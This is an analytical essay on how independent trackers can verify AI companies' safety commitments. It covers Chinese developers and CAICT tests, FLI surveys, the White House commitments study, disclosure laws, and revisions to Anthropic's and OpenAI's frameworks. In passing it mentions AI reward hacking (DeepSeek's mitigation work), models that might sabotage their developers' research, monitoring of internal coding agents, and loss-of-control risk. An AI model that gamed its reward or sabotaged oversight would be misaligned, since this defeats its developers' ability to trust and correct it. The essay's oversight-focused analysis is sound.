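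The claim about Seoul concerns promises that DeepSeek never signed, so nothing it reported under the separate AIIA Commitments could refute the claim. The companies to check are Z.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax, none of which had a published framework in December 2025 by METR's and SaferAI's counts. The Future of Life Institute (2025) did mark Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress, on an indicator sheet from November 2025. But in its full report a month later, the Institute urged Z.ai to publicise its framework, and in July 2026 it stated that Z.ai had no public framework. The November mark may have come from Z.ai itself, since the sheet cites survey answers as the basis for two other companies' marks. AI Frontiers was right about the promise to publish a framework, although the latest check on 01.AI and MiniMax is from December 2025.

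### CAICT's tests, and what an expert missed

CAICT also tests models itself. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, which translates Chinese writing on AI, covers a round from July 2025. CAICT tested 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. Most of the published results are anonymous.

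The totals alone show that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were medium or high risk, because only four models overall were in the two lowest categories. DeepSeek's two models could be the two rated high risk, or neither could be, so a tracker using only the totals could list DeepSeek's share of high-risk models only as "between 0% and 100%".

A better translation wouldn't narrow that range, because the Chinese text doesn't give the names either. Other findings have the same problem. CAICT reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it, but didn't name the model. It did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, where 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

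Even the anonymous results took a specialist some time to find. In 2025 Ding compared three Chinese safety evaluations and concluded that CAICT's had narrowed over time, with a heavy focus on hallucinations. In the 2026 issue he wrote that this was wrong, because he had missed the detailed tests of models that write code. CAICT describes its test set for these models as more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack. Ding reads Chinese, had followed this benchmark since it began in 2024, and had called it the clear standout for regular updates. The report he used for the correction came out in November 2025, four months after the tests, and he was only halfway through its 40 pages when he wrote. A tracker's staff, working for an afternoon with a translation tool, would probably miss more than he did.

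The ratings also don't measure whether companies kept their promises. Signatories of the AIIA Commitments promised to red-team before release, but the commitments contain no threshold, so a developer could red-team conscientiously and still ship a model that CAICT rates as high risk without breaking them. The ratings are better used as a reason to ask what the company's own tests found.

For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Named certificates would be an improvement, but companies decide whether to register, so a missing certificate could mean that a model failed or that the company didn't enter it.

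### Filings that stay with the regulator

Chinese developers also report to the state. CAICT describes a system based on algorithm filings, security assessments and enforcement campaigns, in which companies complete an assessment and a filing before they launch a generative AI service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of registered services but doesn't normally publish the assessments. A tracker's staff can tell that a company filed and roughly when, but they can't see which risks it tested for, how it tested for them, or what it found.

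These files may also cover different risks from the ones companies discussed at Seoul. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said that Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. They depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". So a complete set of filings might contain a lot about prohibited content and very little about risks such as biological weapons.

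Some of what the Chinese state requires of AI companies is publicly visible. For example, companies must label AI-generated content, and anyone who uses the product can check for the label without a document from the company.

### How FLI has treated Chinese companies

FLI has changed its approach over three editions. In July 2025, it gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades but cautioned that its index rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that companies in China rely less on governing themselves because the country already regulates advanced AI.

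By December 2025 this counted in the companies' favour. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers commended several practices that Chinese law requires. It also reported that binding rules on content labels and incident reporting, together with voluntary national standards on risk management, gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. The notes on Chinese law in the grading sheets let reviewers who don't know the rules take them into account.

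The July 2026 edition is much harsher. FLI found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and wrote that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". The change is most visible for Z.ai. In December FLI praised the company for being willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. In July it criticised all three companies for leaving their approach to existential safety to government guidance, which it described as "complete passivity". The two judgements are compatible, because following official instructions in an emergency is different from having no plan of one's own. But a Chinese company trying to improve its grade may be unsure how much deference FLI wants.

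FLI also gave the three companies the same three recommendations, almost word for word, even though Z.ai has answered every survey since July 2025 and DeepSeek did not answer the first of them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The companies may share the same faults, or FLI may have had too little evidence on each to tell them apart.

### Missing safeguards or a different route

FLI's 2026 finding could mean that the companies lack the safeguards a framework would describe, or that they have them but report them elsewhere, whether to regulators, to CAICT, or in Chinese documents that FLI's staff did not find.

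Some of FLI's own evidence supports the second reading. FLI credits Alibaba with a safety strategy that covers both its Qwen team and its security team, and Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". Both are relevant to promises in the AIIA Commitments, and neither company needed a safety framework to put them in place. There are also filings with the state, whatever they contain.

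But the alternative routes have produced little reassurance about severe risks. The July 2025 disclosures were generic, and CAICT still described verifying them as a future task. The AIIA signatories set no thresholds. It's also hard to argue that Chinese regulation or business culture prevents DeepSeek or Alibaba from publishing a risk management framework. Also in July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published one with red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, along with a report on tests of 18 models.

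Chinese developers most likely do real work on content and data security, most of which outsiders can't see, and much less on the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks are meant to address. This is a guess about unseen files, and a tracker shouldn't score companies on it.

The choice between the readings matters less for Z.ai, because it promised at Seoul to publish a framework and a confidential filing in Beijing doesn't fulfil that promise. Alibaba and DeepSeek made no such promise, so a tracker should judge them on the AIIA Commitments, starting with promise V.

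When a company releases an open-weight model, outsiders can test it themselves instead of relying on documents. Concordia AI does this on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. A good result wouldn't prove that the company had tested the model before release, but a bad one would be a reason to doubt that the company's safeguards work, whatever it had told the regulator.

### The situation in 2026

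Concordia AI is probably the best regular source in English on Chinese AI safety. It released its *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* report, with an interactive companion website, on 14 July, and its newsletter, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, had reached its 31st regular brief by the end of October. Several of the recent items concern companies that trackers cover poorly or not at all:

- Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages (September).
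- ByteDance set up a new safety department (October).
- DeepSeek described how it limits reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task (October).
- Moonshot AI restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks (October).

A tracker limited to safety frameworks would record none of this. ByteDance's department is relevant to promise I of the AIIA Commitments, and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is probably relevant to promise VI. Moonshot AI signed neither text, so its cyber restrictions can't be checked against a promise, but a list of refusals would leave out this kind of practice. All four items are leads that a tracker would need to check against the original Chinese sources before giving a mark. They also came too late for FLI's July index.

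In May, Concordia AI reported from its monitoring platform that models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Chinese regulators seem to have noticed the same risks, since the September briefs cover a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks, and a third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework.

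Concordia AI co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, so it has reasons to present Chinese safety work as serious and growing. Its criticism of the July 2025 disclosures suggests that it is still willing to be blunt. But a tracker that relies on it for Chinese companies should check anything that would change a company's mark against a second source.

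### A French and a Korean comparison

Language explains only some of the missing documents. Mistral, a French company, publishes in English for an international market, but by July 2026 it still lacked the full safety framework it had promised. Searching in French is still worthwhile, particularly in records of parliamentary hearings, where executives may describe practices that aren't on the company's website. But such a search is unlikely to find the framework, because a company that wanted credit for one would have little reason to publish it only in French.

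The South Korean company Naver, by contrast, published its framework in English as well as Korean, which made it easy for trackers to include. When a document appears to be missing, a tracker's staff should check whether the company usually publishes in English. If it does, as Mistral does, an English search that finds nothing is fairly good evidence that the document doesn't exist, but the same result is very weak evidence for a company that announces its policies mainly in Chinese.

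### A search routine

Before recording that a company has published nothing, a tracker's staff could work through five steps.

1. **Collect the names.** List the brand, the registered company, its main subsidiaries and its model families, each in the original script. For DeepSeek this means 深度求索 as well as the English name. Add the local terms for the thing sought, such as 安全承诺 (safety commitments), 风险基线 (risk baseline), 红队测试 (red-team testing), 安全评估 (security assessment) and 备案 (filing).
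2. **Search the industry bodies.** A company's own website may not be where its promises or reports are. For China, the places to start are CAICT, the AIIA and CnAISDA, followed by the national standards committees. Other countries need their own list, which should include the industry association and any government safety institute.
3. **Search WeChat.** Chinese institutions often post on this messaging platform first, and Western search engines cover it badly. CAICT published the first results of its safety benchmark there in April 2024, and Concordia AI put up a Chinese summary of its 2025 forum before the full English one. Reposts can help when the original is hard to find. The journalist 汪 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, for example, reproduced the framework in both languages on a Chinese technology news site four days after its release. Posts can disappear, so staff should archive them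 on the day they find them.
4. **Ask a native reader.** Machine translation is good enough to pick out documents worth reading. For the mark itself, someone fluent in the language should read the original, preferably someone who also knows the field, and compare it with any official English version. In promise V, one word in the Chinese text decides whether telling customers is enough.
5. **Keep a log.** Record the date, the terms, the sites searched, who read the results, and what they found. Publish it beside the mark, so that a reader who knows of another document can see that the staff missed it and send it in.

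The log is most useful when a search finds no answer. For the disputed claim about DeepSeek, an entry on the July 2025 disclosure under the AIIA Commitments might read: "CAICT reports that 18 companies took part but does not name them. Concordia AI describes the disclosures as generic. We found no independent confirmation that DeepSeek was among the 18, so this entry is marked 'not observable'. The next step is for someone who reads Chinese to check CAICT's disclosure site for 深度求索 and archive the page."

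## Policies that companies never publish

Even a perfect search can't find a policy that a company hasn't published. Most AI companies, Western ones included, publish little about how they protect their model weights, how employees can report safety concerns, who decides to release a model, and what rules staff follow when using a new model before its public release. A tracker's staff can score the company on not publishing the policy, ask the company about it, or look for a law that requires its disclosure.

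### What stays internal, and why

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the security of model weights. A company that published who can access the weights and how it watches for disloyal staff would be helping thieves, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine the security it describes. But this justifies withholding only the details. In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for statements that would be of little use to a thief. Anthropic stated that it had a programme against insider risks, and OpenAI and Microsoft stated that they had created a secure research environment and controlled access.

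It's harder to justify keeping whistleblowing policies private. By June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one, out of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index. Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its safety framework, but its broader policy on violations of law and company rules remains internal. When FLI asked Meta why its policy was private, Meta replied that all its staff could read it and that its public code of conduct summarised it. Neither point is really a reason to keep the policy private. Companies in other industries are more open. FLI names Volkswagen and Siemens, along with Microsoft, as examples of high transparency, and says that some large companies publish annual statistics on whistleblowing reports. Outsiders also have a particular interest in seeing these policies, because a private one can contain terms that discourage people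 from speaking up.

Companies publish only part of how they make release decisions. Their safety frameworks often name a committee or an executive, but may not explain who decides when people disagree. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without senior executives' agreement. The arrangement at OpenAI was clear to them, and they criticised the company because its leadership can override its safety advisers. Companies almost always keep records of actual decisions private, presumably because they worry that rivals would learn their release plans and that lawyers would quote an overruled objection in court. Those worries are reasonable, but a company could state who has the final say without running either risk.

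Rules for using models internally matter because staff may work with a powerful model for weeks before anyone outside the company can examine it. Some of the risks that frameworks describe, such as a model sabotaging the company's own research, could arise in that period. OpenAI has published how it monitors its internal coding agents for misbehaviour, so a company can evidently describe such rules without revealing much.

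Wang and colleagues note that a company may lack the authority to disclose what it has shared with governments or other companies. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that they had done so but, according to the Future of Life Institute, didn't say which companies had shared information or what kinds of incident were involved.

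Z.ai gave a weaker reason. It told FLI that it has an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI controllable, but hasn't published it because the field is developing rapidly and much is still uncertain. Every safety framework is written under those conditions, and other companies deal with them by publishing dated versions and revising them.

### The White House commitments study

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to score promises about practices that companies mostly keep internal. It covers the eight White House commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023, eight more made that September, and Apple made in July 2024. The researchers used only what the companies had published and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so that each company would control its own score through what it chose to disclose.

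OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta tied at 67%. IBM had 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection AI, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each had 37%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The average company score in Wang and colleagues' study depends on the version. The journal's web page gives 52%, while the published paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results section. The sixteen company scores in the paper add up to 252 of 480 possible points, or 52.5%. That is only four points below 53.3%, so the difference doesn't affect the findings, but anyone who quotes the average should name the version.

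Some indicators were much harder to satisfy than others. Every company reported what its models can do, which is also good marketing. For five indicators, three companies at most earned the point:

| Indicator | Companies with the point | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic | A security standard that mentions an insider risk programme |
| Sharing information with government | Anthropic, OpenAI | Agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models |
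| Red-teaming for every listed risk | Anthropic, OpenAI | Exercises covering all the risk areas in the commitment |
| Empowering trust and safety teams | Google, Inflection AI | Safety assessments before launch, or authority to block malicious users |
| Helping citizens understand AI | None | – |

The first four concern a company's internal workings or its private dealings with governments, where outsiders depend most on what the company chooses to disclose.

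The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against roughly 40% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%. They suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. This may be right, but the scores don't distinguish companies that do more from companies that document more. Forum members may have an advantage in documentation because the Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, and most members are large companies with plenty of people to write documentation.

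Companies scored lowest on weight security, with an average of 17%. Its three indicators are cybersecurity for the weights, a programme against insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero on all three: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9%, which is inconsistent with the rest of the section. Sixteen companies and three indicators make 48 possible points, and 22.9% of those is 11. Only five companies scored above zero and none had full marks, so the total could be 10 at most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had two points each, which leaves Amazon and Google with one each. The total is then eight points, or 16.7%. This matches the 17% in the abstract, which is therefore the figure to quote.

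### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues scored silence as zero. The main objection is that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The researchers defend the rule by noting that the companies made these promises with much publicity and had spoken in favour of transparency. One of the commitments' stated aims was to earn public trust, which is difficult if the public can't see what the companies did. The researchers also argue that most companies could reveal more without losing anything. On weight security, public evidence showed at least one company meeting each indicator, so some disclosure must be possible.

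I find this convincing as a case for scoring disclosure, but a zero isn't evidence that a company broke its promise. Meta's zero for weight security means that the researchers found no adequate public proof that Meta protects its weights in the three ways listed. The 17% average would be the same whether Meta's security was excellent or poor. An accurate headline would therefore be "AI companies don't show how they protect their models" rather than "AI companies fail to protect their models".

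A zero can have at least three causes in this study:

- **The researchers found nothing.** Sometimes there was nothing to find, but companies also bury documents deep in their websites or remove them, so a search can miss something that was public.
- **They found a claim and rejected it.** Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as proof that it encourages people to report AI vulnerabilities. It didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point. Meta claimed credit for sharing information with other companies and governments on the strength of material it had released to everyone. The researchers counted that as public reporting instead.
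- **The promise hardly applied.** Some signatories largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The researchers themselves say that the commitment made little sense for such companies.

The last of these also shows that the scoring is inconsistent. A company with no audio or image models could earn full marks for watermarking, but a company with few weights of its own could get zero for protecting them. A "not applicable" mark would have solved both problems.

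Points can also be misleading. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited constructive steps regardless of contradictory behaviour because the commitment didn't define how much protection was enough.

Wang and colleagues published a justification and references for all 480 marks, so a tracker's staff could go through the zeros and sort them by cause. The staff could also ask companies to list what they have done to meet each commitment. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it says it has taken, and the researchers recommend this approach to the other companies. Such a page is the company's own account, but outsiders can compare it with the original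 promises and see which commitments have no actions listed.

### FLI's survey

If a company hasn't published something, the next step is to ask. Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, did so a year after the White House commitments. According to Wang and colleagues, she contacted the first seven signatories, and all but Inflection AI replied.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs a more systematic survey. It has 34 questions, although FLI's methodology says 35. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about external testing before release, three about internal use, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most are multiple choice, with space for comments. Companies can skip any question, and FLI asks them not to include confidential information because it publishes all the answers. The survey can therefore reveal facts that companies had no strong reason to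 hide, but not the information they most want to keep secret.

Three of seven companies answered in summer 2025, five of eight that winter, and five of nine in 2026. The total stayed at five in 2026 because Meta answered and xAI didn't.

The 2026 answers contain several things that a reader of the companies' public documents could easily have missed:

- **OpenAI** said that outsiders finished their safety tests only after the model was already in broad use inside the company. It also said that it has no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body when tests show that a model exceeds its own limit for acceptable risk.
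- **Google DeepMind** said that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations, and that the model card summary didn't mention them. It pays its external testers, and it has the final say on what the model card reports about their findings.
- **Meta** said that it is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of its safety framework, anonymously if they choose.
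- **Z.ai** said that it had commissioned no independent safety testing before release. It also confirmed that it has published no official safety framework, which settles the doubt raised by FLI's November 2025 indicator sheet, at least for 2026.

Companies' survey answers also affected their scores. FLI rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria and, like the White House study, gave 0 where it had no information. Google scored 5.6, slightly above OpenAI's 5.4, even though OpenAI has a public policy and Google doesn't. xAI's 1.0 came from its answers to the previous survey. Z.ai answered the 2026 survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions and got 0.

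All of this is self-reported, and some answers are easy to embellish because the survey's design usually lets a respondent tell which option is best. Z.ai ticked every item on the list of emergency preparations, including a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. That may well be true, but a company that hadn't run such a test would find it harder to answer a question such as "When did you last test this, and what went wrong?"

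Unflattering answers deserve more trust than favourable ones. Z.ai said that it commissioned no outside testing, and OpenAI said that its tests came late, though neither company had anything to gain by saying so. A tracker could reasonably record these admissions as facts and the favourable answers as claims.

The raw answers are also worth checking, because the appendix from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) contains some inconsistencies. Google DeepMind ticked the option for having described all later changes in its documentation, but commented that the model card summary had left them out. FLI seems to have printed the same answer in OpenAI's column by mistake, since the answer refers to Google's model. Google DeepMind also reported that its framework was fully implemented, while FLI's grading sheet lists implementation as in progress. FLI's staff may have disagreed with the company or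 carried over an older mark.

### The Brennan Center's written requests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies open questions. On 18 December 2024 it e-mailed signatories of the White House commitments and of the AI Election Accord, an agreement on deceptive AI content in elections that companies announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. It listed the information it already had and asked each company to describe in writing the specific actions it had taken, if possible under each numbered commitment. It warned the companies that it would use their responses and the listed documents to judge whether they had kept their commitments.

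The published correspondence, which opens with Amazon's reply from Schrantz (2025), shows how much the answers varied. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, replied the same day by pointing to an existing blog post. Arm, the chip designer, asked which day the deadline was, because the request said "Monday, January 16th" and the 16th was a Thursday, and then sent one paragraph. Google answered a day late but went through the White House commitments by number. Amazon took until 28 January, after a reminder and several staff absences, and didn't follow the numbering.

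Amazon's reply covers red-teaming, outside researchers, industry partnerships and watermarks. On security, Schrantz describes services that Amazon sells, such as encryption of customers' data and private connections to its models. The reply doesn't mention the commitment to protect unreleased model weights or to guard against insiders. Google worked through the numbered list of commitments, so it had to write something under that heading. It said that it develops, trains and stores its models within its own infrastructure, where central security teams support its security framework. It then moved on to industry initiatives and didn't mention a programme against insider threats.

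Neither reply would probably have changed Amazon's mark for weight security in the White House study, but the correspondence is still useful. Before the request, nobody could tell whether Amazon had just not thought to publish anything on insider threats. Now we know that the Brennan Center asked about the commitments and Amazon chose to write about other things. That is weak evidence that Amazon had little it was willing to say. The evidence would be stronger if the Brennan Center had followed up with a direct question, such as "Do you have a programme to detect insider threats to model weights? Please answer yes, no or decline to say."

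Open requests and surveys work best together. An open request lets a company mention practices that the tracker's staff hadn't thought of, while a closed survey question is harder to evade. In both cases the staff should publish the question, the date, any reminder and the full reply. If a company doesn't respond, they should write, for example, "Asked twice, no reply" instead of leaving the cell empty, so that readers know the company was asked.

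### What the law makes public

Since 2025, laws have started to require some of the documents that trackers used to request as a favour. They don't make everything public. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, both divide information between the public and the authorities:

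| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What they may remove | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
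| What only authorities receive | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and incident reports | The full framework and model reports, and incident reports |
| Who has to do it | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only those with over $500 million in annual revenue need a framework | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |

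SB 53 covers several topics that companies like to keep internal. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights, governs its own decisions, and manages catastrophic risks from internal use. A general description can satisfy this requirement, so trackers shouldn't expect much detail. But if a company removes something from a published document, it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can. A tracker can record that explanation, such as "withheld for cybersecurity reasons", which is better than entering a zero.

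Whistleblowing policies remain easier to hide. SB 53, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, requires an internal channel for anonymous reports and monthly updates to whoever made the report. A company can comply without showing outsiders the policy. The EU code mentions publishing the policy on a website only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows the Californian law, including its revenue threshold. But according to the Future of Life Institute, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and both states require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Signatories of the EU code have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on severity, and must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days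 of resolving the incident.

These reports go to authorities. California will publish annual summaries from 2027, but they will be anonymous and combined, so a tracker won't be able to match an incident to a company. CAICT's anonymous test results have a similar problem.

The thresholds leave out some developers that trackers should care about. A well-funded startup with little revenue can train a frontier model in California without publishing a framework, although it must still publish a basic report on the model and report incidents. For efficient developers, the limits on computing power matter more. DeepSeek's V3, which anyone can download, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The usual rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a thirtieth of the Californian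 threshold and a third of the European one.

Another limit in Europe is that the code applies only to companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. Meta declined to sign. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have taken no public position. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act if it offers its models in the EU, but it can show compliance in other ways, which may produce different documents.

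Companies also publish compliance documents in unfamiliar places. Anthropic's trust website has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for the Californian and European rules and separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy that trackers usually read. In FLI's survey, Anthropic ticked "Yes, internally" when asked whether it had a plan for keeping advanced AI safe, and linked to that framework. A tracker's staff should search trust centres and legal pages as well as the research blog. They should also cite the section and date of any legal text they rely on, because these rules are new and New York amended its law before it took effect.

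### Mistral and the document nobody can read

By June 2026 Mistral still hadn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), it hadn't submitted a report to the G7's voluntary disclosure scheme either. Mistral says on its trust website that it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but FLI couldn't find the policy.

But Mistral has also signed the EU code. A signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class has to write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office access to the full text. Mistral's largest models are probably in that class, so the company could have a complete framework that the AI Office can read but trackers can't. The code doesn't always require a public summary, so the lack of one doesn't prove that Mistral has ignored its duties.

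FLI's reviewers gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks, which suggests that the company has no process for severe risks. That would be wrong if the AI Office holds a serious framework from Mistral. Mistral would still not have kept its Seoul promise, though, because it promised to *publish* a framework. A confidential copy in Brussels doesn't fulfil that promise, just as a filing in Beijing doesn't fulfil Z.ai's. The failure would even be harder to excuse, since Mistral would already have done most of the work and could publish a version without the sensitive parts.

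A tracker should therefore split the question, so that a firm verdict on one part doesn't spill over into the others:

| Question about Mistral | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did it publish a framework by February 2025, as promised? | Not kept | None found by METR, SaferAI or FLI |
| Had it published one by June 2026? | No | FLI's grading sheet |
| Has it given the AI Office a framework? | Not observable | It signed the code, but no public confirmation found |
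| Does it have a whistleblowing policy? | Claimed, text not public | Mistral's trust website |
| Does it follow its own safety rules? | Not observable | No public rules to compare with its conduct |

A few e-mails could change some of these marks. The tracker's staff could ask Mistral whether and when it submitted a framework to the AI Office. The answer would reveal no safety or commercial secrets, so a refusal would be hard to justify. They could also check whether the European Commission lists any of Mistral's models as posing systemic risk, since the AI Act requires it to publish such a list. Anyone living in the EU can also request documents from the Commission. It would probably refuse to release the framework itself on commercial grounds, but its reply might confirm that the framework exists. The staff could then change the third mark to "submitted, content not public" and leave the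 first as it is.

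## Practices that change while the text stays the same

A company's published safety framework and its revisions show outsiders only what the company promised at each date. Anthropic makes its versions unusually easy to compare. Its version log (Anthropic, 2026) lists eight versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to May 2026, with marked-up copies of four.

Comparing the first two versions of Anthropic's policy shows that in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between rounds of model evaluations from three months to six. The comparison doesn't show that the latest round had finished three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, or that the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself when it released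 the new version, and judged that they posed minimal risk.

### Four combinations of text and practice

Text and practice can each change or stay the same, which gives four cases:

| | Practice changes | Practice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Text changes | OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework and its pre-release tests (April 2025) | Anthropic removes its pause pledge (February 2026), on the evidence so far |
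| Text stays the same | Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations (July 2026) | Nothing to find |

OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) named persuasion as one of four risks tracked under its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and announced that it would stop testing models for it before release. It planned to rely instead on usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning, and on monitoring after release, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune report. Comparing the two versions of the framework would reveal the deletion. The announcement disclosed the change in testing, which a tracker's staff could check by looking for persuasion tests in later model reports.

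Military use is another, slower example. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all once banned military applications, but between 2024 and 2026 gradually reversed course and sought defence partnerships.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 without changing its written policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a revision on 8 July, but the company didn't need to revise anything to halt the evaluations, because it had clarified in April that it was free to pause development or take similar measures whenever it thought this appropriate. A tracker that covered only frameworks would have missed the change.

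A company can also do less than an unchanged text appears to require. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the wording ambiguous and read it as requiring the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. Critics found the problem by checking the model report against the framework, and comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed it.

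In the last case, neither the text nor the practice changes. Someone who reads only the text can't tell this case from one in which the practice has changed. A tracker that records "no change since the last review" should therefore state that this refers to the text, and separately give the date when someone last observed the practice.

### The removed pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February.

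*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists several other changes to the text. Anthropic had promised much stronger protection for the weights of later, more capable models. It now only recommends that the whole industry have protection good enough to stop state-backed thieves. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of misalignment.

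The old pledge was weaker than its reputation. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

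Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old policy had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding them could have forced a slowdown. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

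Anthropic is not known to have weakened its practices with the change. Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any existing safeguard, and it still commits to keep the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it activated in May 2025. It is also not known to have paused under the old pledge, so the change did not end any known practice of pausing.

Some practices arguably improved. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals and its progress on them. In April it reported that it had met two, by launching ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on data retention. These are the company's own claims, since it chooses the goals and judges the results itself, but anyone can read the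 reports.

The lack of any known weakening is still fairly weak evidence, because the pledge concerned a situation that may not have arisen yet. The promise of an affirmative case came closer to being tested. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, the new version of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. This isn't proof of bad faith, since Anthropic published a report on a related subject, the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But changing the text can cancel a duty that was about to apply, even if staff do nothing differently that day.

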